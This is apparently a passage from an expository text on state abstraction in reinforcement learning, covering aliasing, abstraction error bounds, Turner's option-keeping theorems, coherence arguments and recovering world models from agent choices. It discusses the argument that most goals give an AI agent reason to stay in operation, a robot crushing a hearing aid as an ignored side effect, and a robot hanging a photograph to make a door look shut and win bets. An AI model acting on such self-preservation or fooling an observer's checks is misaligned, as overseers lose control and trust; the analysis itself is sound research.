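Aliasing harms an agent most when the merged situations require opposite actions. Singh and colleagues give a two-state example, which can be pictured as a robot that must carry parcels back and forth between a west room and an east room that look identical to its camera. The exit is on the right in the west room and on the left in the east room. The robot receives a reward of 1 for going through the exit. If it goes the other way, it hits a wall, stays where it is and receives a reward of −1.

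The table gives the expected total reward at $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Policy | Start in the west room | Start in the east room |
|---|---|---|
| always go right | −8 | −10 |
| toss a coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| alternate, starting with right | 10 | 8 |
| choose the exit, knowing the room | 10 | 10 |

A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. The robot's observation never changes, so its only deterministic memoryless policies are always going right and always going left. Each succeeds at most once and then hits a wall forever. Choosing by coin toss keeps the robot from getting stuck, since it picks the correct direction half the time in either room. Multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every entry in the table by 100, so Singh and colleagues conclude that merging just two states can reduce the agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

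Alternating works because the robot's last action reveals where it is. After going right, the robot is in the east room, whether it went through the exit or hit the wall. A state map that records the last action therefore splits the single cell into two, and from the second step on the robot can act as well as if it could see the room.

An agent that can use its whole history never needs to randomize, because after any history at least one action has the highest expected value. Randomness helps only when the agent cannot make some distinction it needs. Commenters on the online post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* compare the two-state example to the absent-minded driver, a decision theory puzzle in which a driver comes to two identical exits and, at the second, cannot remember passing the first. In the usual version, the first exit is worth 0, the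 second 4, and driving past both 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, one who never exits gets 1, and one who exits with probability 1/3 each time averages 4/3.

Aliasing can also leave a memoryless agent without a policy that is best from every starting point. Suppose two corridors lead to junctions that look alike. Turning left earns 100 and turning right loses 100 at the first junction, and the rewards are reversed at the second. Any policy that does better from one corridor does worse from the other. An MDP, by contrast, always has a policy that is best from every state. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by average reward per step when states are hidden, which gives each policy a single score.

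*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, but adds that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observed tasks. The alternative is to estimate the hidden state from memory. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call such methods "notoriously expensive".

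An agent can sometimes detect aliasing from its own value estimates. Suppose the two corridors lead instead to halls that look alike. The first hall always gives a reward of 2 at the next step, the second gives nothing, and the robot uses each corridor equally often. A method that looks only one step ahead gives the merged hall a value of 1 and, at $\gamma = 0.9$, each corridor a value of 0.9. A method that averages the total discounted reward after each corridor gives 1.8 for the first and 0 for the second. The two methods would agree if the perceived states were Markov. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes* (2024) uses such a gap, called the λ-discrepancy, as an extra training loss. In its experiments, agents trained to reduce the gap often did significantly better than the same agents with a single value function, and never did worse.

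### Indifference within a cell

An agent can't prefer one situation to another if its state map merges them into the same perceived state. If two actions lead to each perceived state with the same probabilities, they have the same expected utility under every utility function over perceived states, so changing the utilities can't make the agent prefer one of them. That would require a finer state map.

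Merging states can make an agent ignore side effects on things the states omit. Suppose the hearing aid lies on the door robot's path, and the robot's states record only its position and the door. The robot reaches the door in five steps if it drives over the hearing aid and six if it goes round. It earns 1 for every step it begins at the door. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route is worth 95.1 and the detour 94.1, so the robot crushes the hearing aid to save one step. If both routes took five steps, they would have equal value and the robot's choice would depend on how its program breaks ties.

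A perceived state for "hearing aid crushed" would let the designer set a penalty for it, and a penalty of 2 would be enough to make the robot take the detour. But the designer would first have to think of the hearing aid, and of everything else the robot could damage.

Some methods remove facts from the states automatically. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, start from a description of the task as a list of true-or-false facts. Their algorithm selects the facts that matter most for utility, adds any fact that can influence these, and drops the rest. They can bound the resulting loss. In a simple case, where the dropped facts change utility by at most $\delta$ per step and do not influence the facts that remain, the agent loses at most

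$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, dropping facts worth at most 0.01 per step reduces utility by at most 1 in total. However, this bound covers only what the designer put into the utility function. If the hearing aid is not included there, its $\delta$ is 0, so the algorithm drops it and the bound on the loss is 0.

A second version of the algorithm also ignores unlikely influences on the facts it keeps. If pushing had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the door's lock, and a broken lock let the door swing open, this version might leave the lock out of the model. Dearden and Boutilier give error bounds for this version too, but note that tight, predictable bounds are hard to obtain.

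### Faster learning and transfer

The same indifference lets an agent learn quickly. Suppose the robot on the track has ten irrelevant lamps beside it instead of one. With three positions, 1,024 lamp settings and two actions, there are 6,144 combinations of state and action. At fifty trials each, the robot needs 307,200 trials. If it merges all the lamp settings, it needs 300, and what it learns also applies to lamp settings it has never seen. This is useful as long as the lamps are irrelevant, but an agent that merges real doors with photographs of doors will also apply what it learned from the doors to the photographs.

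Dearden and Boutilier suggest using the policy from the merged problem as a set of default reactions. When the agent has time before it must act, it searches ahead through the original states from its current one, which can correct some of the mistakes that merging causes. It uses the values from the merged problem to estimate the value of the states where the search stops.

The time spent building the map reduces these savings. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* proposes that a good abstraction should be easy to create, speed up learning or planning, and still allow nearly optimal behaviour. Any two of these are trivial to achieve. An abstraction with a single state and a single action is easy to create and leaves nothing to learn, but the agent may behave badly. Keeping every state separate is easy and still allows optimal behaviour, but does not speed up learning. Solving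 the whole task first and then merging states with the same optimal action gives a small map that can represent the best policy, but the agent has already done the learning that the map was meant to speed up.

A map that takes a lot of work to build can still be worthwhile if the agent reuses it for other tasks. Abel and his colleagues build such maps from a sample of tasks, merging two states only if this would be safe in nearly all of the sampled tasks. They prove that if a kind of merging keeps the loss small in a single task, the map built from the sample keeps the expected loss small over the whole range of tasks. The method assumes that the agent is told which pairs are safe to merge in each sampled task, which Abel calls unrealistic.

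In experiments in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, these maps reduced the amount of experience agents needed in simple domains. Abel cautions that the tasks were too simple to support any substantive conclusion except that the maps can sometimes help. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) extends the idea to tasks with continuous states, where an agent cannot keep a separate table entry for each state. Simple learning algorithms became effective on new problems when they used a map learned on earlier ones. A more recent example is V-JEPA 2's encoder (2025), which carried over from internet video to robot arms in new laboratories, though its latent states are continuous rather than a small set of cells.

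## How the choice of states shapes conclusions about agents

Merging states changes what an agent does. It can also change what theorists conclude about agents in general, because many such conclusions depend on the number of states or on which situations count as the same.

### Do most reward functions favour keeping options open?

Alex Turner and his co-authors proved that in many MDPs, the optimal policies for most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. The theorems support the familiar argument that most goals would give an AI agent a reason to stay in operation, because an agent that no longer exists has no options.

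Turner illustrates the idea with a small diagram in which the agent starts by going down or right. Going down leads to a single final state, where the agent stays forever, while going right leads to further choices that end in one of three other final states. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the discount factor is close to 1. The rewards along the way hardly matter, so the best policy is to go to the final state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. An agent that maximized only the next reward would go right with probability 1/2.

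Critics object that the theorist decided to draw the lower outcome as one state. If it is really $k$ states that happen to look similar, and the agent can choose among them, there are $3+k$ final states and the probability becomes

$$\frac{3}{3+k}$$

| How the lower outcome enters the model | Probability that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| one state | 0.75 |
| 3 states, independent rewards | 0.5 |
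| 9 states, independent rewards | 0.25 |
| a million states, independent rewards | 0.000003 |
| a million states that must share one reward | 0.75 |
| a million states, independent rewards, and chance picks the state | 0.875 |

The last row would apply if the million states differed only in flickering pixels. Going down is then worth the average of a million rewards, which is almost exactly 1/2 if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of the other three rewards exceeds 1/2 with probability 7/8. Splitting a state therefore favours going down only if the agent controls which copy it gets and the copies can have different rewards.

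Turner once accepted a version of the objection but now rejects it. He replies that the theorist does not get to choose the states. A program that plays the video game Pac-Man receives game screens and outputs moves. If the current screen and the latest move are enough to predict the next screen, then the format of the screens and moves, together with the rules of the game, determines the MDP. Someone who says that losing to a ghost is a million states is making a checkable claim about the program's input. The claim also implies that a designer could give each of those states a different reward.

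This is a good answer to anyone who splits an outcome arbitrarily, but it is less conclusive for an agent like the door robot. The robot's camera can't distinguish a shut door from a photograph of one, so the latest image is not enough to predict the next, and the robot's state has to include something from its history. If the state is the whole history, the preference for open options disappears. Suppose the agent in the diagram has two actions at every step, including in the final states, where its actions change only the record of what it did. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible records, and half of them begin with "right". If each record has an independent reward, going right is optimal with probability 1/2 in any environment. Shorter summaries of the history give other answers, and the input format does not determine which summary the agent uses.

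The theorems keep the states fixed and vary the reward, but an encoder trained to match bisimulation distances would learn different states for a different reward, because it uses the reward to decide which images to merge. One could count raw images instead, since training does not change them, but the count would then depend on details such as whether a robot can choose which way to face when it stops. If it can face 360 directions at the lower outcome and only one at each of the other three, the probability is 3/363, or about 0.008. If it can face 360 directions at all four, the probability is 3/4 again.

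If nobody knows the encoding, the best option is to average over the possible encodings. Someone who thinks the lower outcome is equally likely to be one state or nine should put the probability at 1/2. Even a known encoding does not determine how likely each reward function is. A designer who rewards Pac-Man for its score gives the same reward to many screens, much as in the row where a million states share one reward. Turner's reply shows that the number of states can be a matter of fact, but a forecast about real agents requires knowing that number and using a realistic distribution over rewards.

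### Every policy maximizes some utility function

A related dispute concerns whether an intelligent agent must have goals. Coherence arguments start from rules for consistent choice. One rule, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, minus the payments. Economists call this a money pump. An agent that obeys all the rules behaves as though it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Some people infer that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning it will reliably act to make certain outcomes more likely.

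Rohin Shah has argued against this inference, as Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes. His main point concerns utility functions over histories. Take any policy $\Pi$, however senseless, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \Pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\Pi$ gets 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. (If the interaction can end, the agent might deviate once to keep it going and collect more later. Giving it 0 forever after its first deviation prevents this.) A robot that twitches at random moments therefore maximizes a utility function that gives 1 for exactly those twitches.

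The online post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* presents Shah's argument as two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximizing a utility function therefore does not make an agent goal-directed. The post accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also disagrees with Shah, arguing that the rules of coherence apply to behaviour together with the agent's own preferences and beliefs. An observer may be able to invent preferences that fit a robot's behaviour, but the robot is still incoherent if its actual preferences are different.

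The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, gives the example of an airline that claims to have money-pumped its passengers. The passengers are not worried, because they care about more than where they end up.

A three-step example shows how coarser states give the claim some content. A robot starts in the hall with three units of charge. At each step it can stay or move to the next room in a loop from hall to kitchen to study and back to the hall. Each move uses one unit of charge, and staying uses none. There are eight possible histories. An observer sees the robot move three times and end in the hall with an empty battery.

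| What utility depends on | Number of distinct outcomes | Can three moves be the single best plan? |
|---|---|---|
| the whole history | 8 | yes |
| the final room and the remaining charge | 4 | yes, but only if an empty battery in the hall is better than a full one |
| the final room alone | 3 | no, because staying put does equally well |
| the final room, plus a bonus that rises with the remaining charge | 4 | no, because staying put does better |

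In the third row, three moves can still tie for best, because a utility function that assigns every room the same number makes every plan optimal. Coarse states alone therefore do not rule out any plan. In the last row, no utility function of this kind can make three moves optimal. Staying put and going round the loop both end in the hall, so the hall's number cancels when the two are compared, and staying put leaves the robot with more charge.

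An observer who calls the robot's behaviour circular is treating the hall at the end of the trip as the same state as the hall at the start, even though three steps have passed and the robot now has a record of them. Whether an agent's choices are incoherent therefore depends on the state map the observer chooses. One sensible map merges histories that the agent's training never scores differently. If training rewards only the final room and saved charge, it will tend to remove pointless loops, so an observer can expect a well-trained robot not to make them. This expectation comes from facts about the training, not from the rules of coherence.

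Coarse states can also rule out reasonable goals. If the robot is a night watchman, it should go round the loop, but no utility function over the final room alone can favour the loop over staying in the hall. If the map also records which rooms the robot has visited, a utility function can express the watchman's task, and the map still merges histories that differ only in timing.

### When a coarse description gives the right choice

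People often make decisions using coarse descriptions of the world. Someone choosing between two umbrellas does not list every way the rest of their life could go. Savage called such a coarse description a small world and the fully detailed one the grand world. He thought choosing a good small world was a matter of judgement and experience.

Acts in his theory assign outcomes to states, and each state of the small world is a cell $B$ that contains many states of the grand world. A coarse outcome $c$, such as "no draught", is really a gamble, because its detailed consequences depend on which detailed state is true. Let $\bar U(B,c)$ be the average detailed utility when the true state lies in $B$ and the act gives $c$. The two ways of scoring an act $f$ are

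$$\text{coarse: } \sum_B P(B)\,u(f(B)) \qquad\qquad \text{detailed: } \sum_B P(B)\,\bar U(B, f(B))$$

They rank all acts alike if there are numbers $u(c)$ and $v(B)$ such that

$$\bar U(B,c) = u(c) + v(B) \quad \text{for every } B \text{ and } c.$$

The second term does not affect the ranking of acts because it adds the same amount to every act's score. This condition is weaker than requiring utility to be constant on each cell, since only the averages have to match. In Savage's theory, those averages stay fixed because acts do not change the probabilities of states. But when an agent acts repeatedly, its policy can change the mix of detailed states within a cell, as the earlier examples of merging showed.

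Suppose a robot has time to shut only one of two doors. The wind will come from the north with probability 0.4 and from the south with probability 0.6, and shutting the door on the windward side prevents a draught. Preventing a draught has utility 1 in the small world. In the grand world, the north wind is icy, so preventing a draught has utility 3 when the wind is from the north and 1 when it is from the south.

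| Act | North wind | South wind | Coarse score | Detailed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut the north door | no draught | draught | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| shut the south door | draught | no draught | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The coarse description favours the wrong door. Changing the utility of "no draught" would not fix this, because it would multiply both coarse scores by the same factor. A finer set of outcomes, with "icy draught" worth −3 and "mild draught" worth −1, satisfies the condition, and both descriptions then favour the north door.

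A robot that uses the detailed description can also mislead an observer who uses the coarse one. This robot values shutting the north door as much as having a device that prevents draughts two times out of three, whatever the wind. The observer would conclude that the robot thinks a north wind has probability 2/3, when the robot thinks the probability is 0.4. All the robot's choices between draughts and no draughts would fit this mistaken conclusion. Savage knew that choices in a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities.

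### Reading a model from an agent's choices

An agent that does only one task reveals little about its beliefs, even if the observer describes outcomes correctly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue many goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

The method offers the agent bets on its own future. For example, to estimate how often a push shuts the door, an observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by succeeding at most $k$ times in ten pushes or by succeeding more than $k$ times. The robot has to commit to one of them with its first action. If a push works with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A competent robot therefore bets on "more than $k$" up to $k=7$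 and on "at most $k$" from $k=8$. From the switch at eight out of ten, the observer estimates the probability as 0.8.

The agent does not have to be perfect. Let $\delta$ be its maximum failure rate, so that for every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $n$ be the depth of the goals it can handle, which is the number of subgoals it must meet in order. If the true transition probability is $p$, the estimate is wrong by at most

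$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $n=101$, the error bound is 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one with a failure rate of 1/2. But the agent can be ignorant of rare events. At $p=0.001$ and the same depth, the bound is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is more than four times the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step imply no useful bound. Such an agent needs to know which action is more likely to work, but it doesn't need to know the probabilities.

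The proof assumes a deterministic agent that fully observes a finite environment and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to partially observed environments. For random choice, the proof requires $\delta$ below 1/2. This is because the two ways of meeting the goal in the bets have chances that add up to 1, so an agent that picks between them by coin toss succeeds half the time if it carries out the rest of the task well. That is always at least half as good as the best choice, yet $p$ cannot be inferred from the coin toss. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at goals with two alternatives, rather than at every goal of a given depth, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$.

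These theorems recover the probabilities of moving between states, but the observer has to supply the states, because the goals refer to them. Suppose the door robot's observer uses only the states "looks open" and "looks shut", and the bets are about how often the door looks shut after a push. The robot can win a bet on "more than $k$" by hanging the photograph before it pushes, because the door will then look shut every time. It therefore bets on "more than $k$" for every $k$ below ten, and the observer concludes that pushing always works. The robot understands its environment perfectly, but the observer's two states are not Markov, so there was no single probability to recover.

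Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much one learns from an agent with a single goal. The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and the observer at first considers all transition probabilities equally likely. The observer then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function over states. For any reward function that is not constant, this conveys exactly

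$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

about the environment. The proof rests on a symmetry. If one swaps the effects of two actions in a state, an environment in which one policy is best becomes an environment in which another is best. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$.

For a robot with three positions and two actions, the optimal policy conveys 3 bits about the environment, whose full description needs 12 independent probabilities. If the observer also distinguishes whether a lamp is on or off, there are six states and the policy conveys 6 bits. With ten lamps, there are 3,072 states and the policy conveys 3,072 bits. But if the lamps have no effect, the policy just repeats the same three choices for every lamp setting. The extra bits come from the observer's starting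 assumptions, which allowed each lamp setting to change what the actions do. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any starting assumptions that stay the same when one relabels the actions. The assumptions of an observer who already knows that the lamps are irrelevant don't meet this condition, because swapping two actions under only one lamp setting would make the lamps relevant. As in Turner's diagram, the number of bits depends on how many states the theorist starts with.

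An agent's behaviour gives some evidence about its states. If a deterministic agent acts differently after two histories while pursuing the same goal, its state map must put them in different cells. But acting the same way after both does not show that they share a cell. A robot that always pushes might have a single perceived state, or it might track the door, the photograph and the weather and find that pushing is best in every case. An observer can narrow this down by giving the robot new goals, such as staying away from the door while a lamp is on. Two histories that lead to the same behaviour under every goal and every later observation could share a cell, but the agent may still store them separately.

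### The distinctions an agent's body allows

One can derive states from the agent's sensors and actions instead of inferring them from its behaviour. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that affects an animal and that the animal can affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different Umwelten. Ay and Löhr (2015) formalise this idea mathematically in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*.

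We can describe an agent by the distinctions it can make. Suppose the agent sorts all physical states into $n$ classes. A distinction is then any set of physical states for which the class of the current state determines whether that state is in the set. The distinctions are exactly the unions of classes, so there are $2^n$ of them, including the empty set. The agent can also negate any distinction and combine distinctions with "and" and "or". A collection of sets with these properties, extended to infinite sequences of sets, is a σ-algebra.

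When there are infinitely many states, the σ-algebra contains more information than the classes. For example, an agent might be able to recognize any particular temperature, and any list of particular temperatures, but not a range. Each temperature is then in its own class, just as it would be if the agent perceived temperature perfectly, but the agent cannot tell whether the temperature is above 20 degrees.

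Ay and Löhr define two σ-algebras. The larger one describes, from an outside observer's perspective, the structure that the agent's sensors and actions use. Its construction starts with the distinctions that the sensors make immediately. It then distinguishes two physical states whenever some action gives them different probabilities of landing in a set already in the collection, and repeats this step without limit. With finitely many states, this is the partition-refinement method for bisimulation, with sensor readings in place of rewards. The smaller σ-algebra, which they propose as the Umwelt, contains only what is accessible from the agent's own perspective.

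The door robot has four physical states, because the door can be open or shut and a photograph can be up or down. The construction gives a surprising result if the robot can also take the photograph down.

1. The camera separates the state with an open door and no photograph from the other three, which all look shut.
2. If the robot does nothing for a step, a visible shut door may blow open, while the photograph still looks shut. This separates the visible shut door from the two states with the photograph up.
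3. Nothing separates those two, because in this example the door's position after a step does not depend on its position before. Once the photograph is down, the robot therefore gets no evidence about whether the door was shut behind it.

The result is three classes: visibly open, visibly shut and photograph up. The smaller σ-algebra cannot contain a distinction that the larger one lacks, so the robot's Umwelt does not include whether the door is shut behind the photograph, which is the fact the designer cares about. If the draughts were gentler, so that a shut door tended to stay shut, taking the photograph down would reveal something about the door's earlier position, and the larger σ-algebra would have a fourth class.

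The Umwelt depends on what the agent can sense and do, not on what anyone wants from it, so it is a neutral starting point for a utility function. However, a designer needs a model of the whole environment to work it out. Ay and Löhr also prove that, under certain continuity and compactness conditions, one can simplify the dynamics of the world without changing anything that happens inside the agent, so someone who sees only the agent's internal process cannot tell the two worlds apart.

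### States defined by goals

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) take the opposite approach and derive states from what the agent wants. They point out that reinforcement learning usually treats states as a description of the facts and adds rewards afterwards. They argue that, for a person or an animal, no description is correct for every purpose. On a busy road, someone who wants to cross needs to know where the crossing is and whether the signal is green, while someone who wants a taxi needs to know which approaching cars are taxis and whether they are free.

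Their inspiration is the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who lived around the seventh century. He held that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. For example, various objects count as cups because people can drink from them.

Formally, a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A telic state is a class of distributions that the goal ranks as equal. For example, if you are walking to the park and care only about getting there, all routes that reach it are equivalent. Once you also want coffee on the way, routes that pass your favourite café are no longer equivalent to those that don't.

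A telic state therefore groups the possible results of an agent's policies, whereas a perceived state groups the situations the agent may be in now. The door robot has three one-step plans, which are to push, to hang the photograph or to do nothing. If the goal is to make a shut door as likely as possible, hanging the photograph and doing nothing belong to the same telic state, because neither touches the door, and pushing belongs to another. If the goal concerns the image, the three plans have different chances of success, so each has its own telic state. (The first goal is a preference over experiences only if the robot's model gives the probability of a shut door after each experience.) The physical states, the robot's abilities and its Umwelt are the same in both cases.

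This approach explains why an agent with a clear goal can ignore so much. To simplify the problem, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment. A robot with a camera would still need some other set of states to learn that model. Turner's question about what most reward functions favour also makes no sense over telic states, because the states change with the goal. For the same reason, a designer who has not yet decided what the robot should value cannot use telic states to describe the options.
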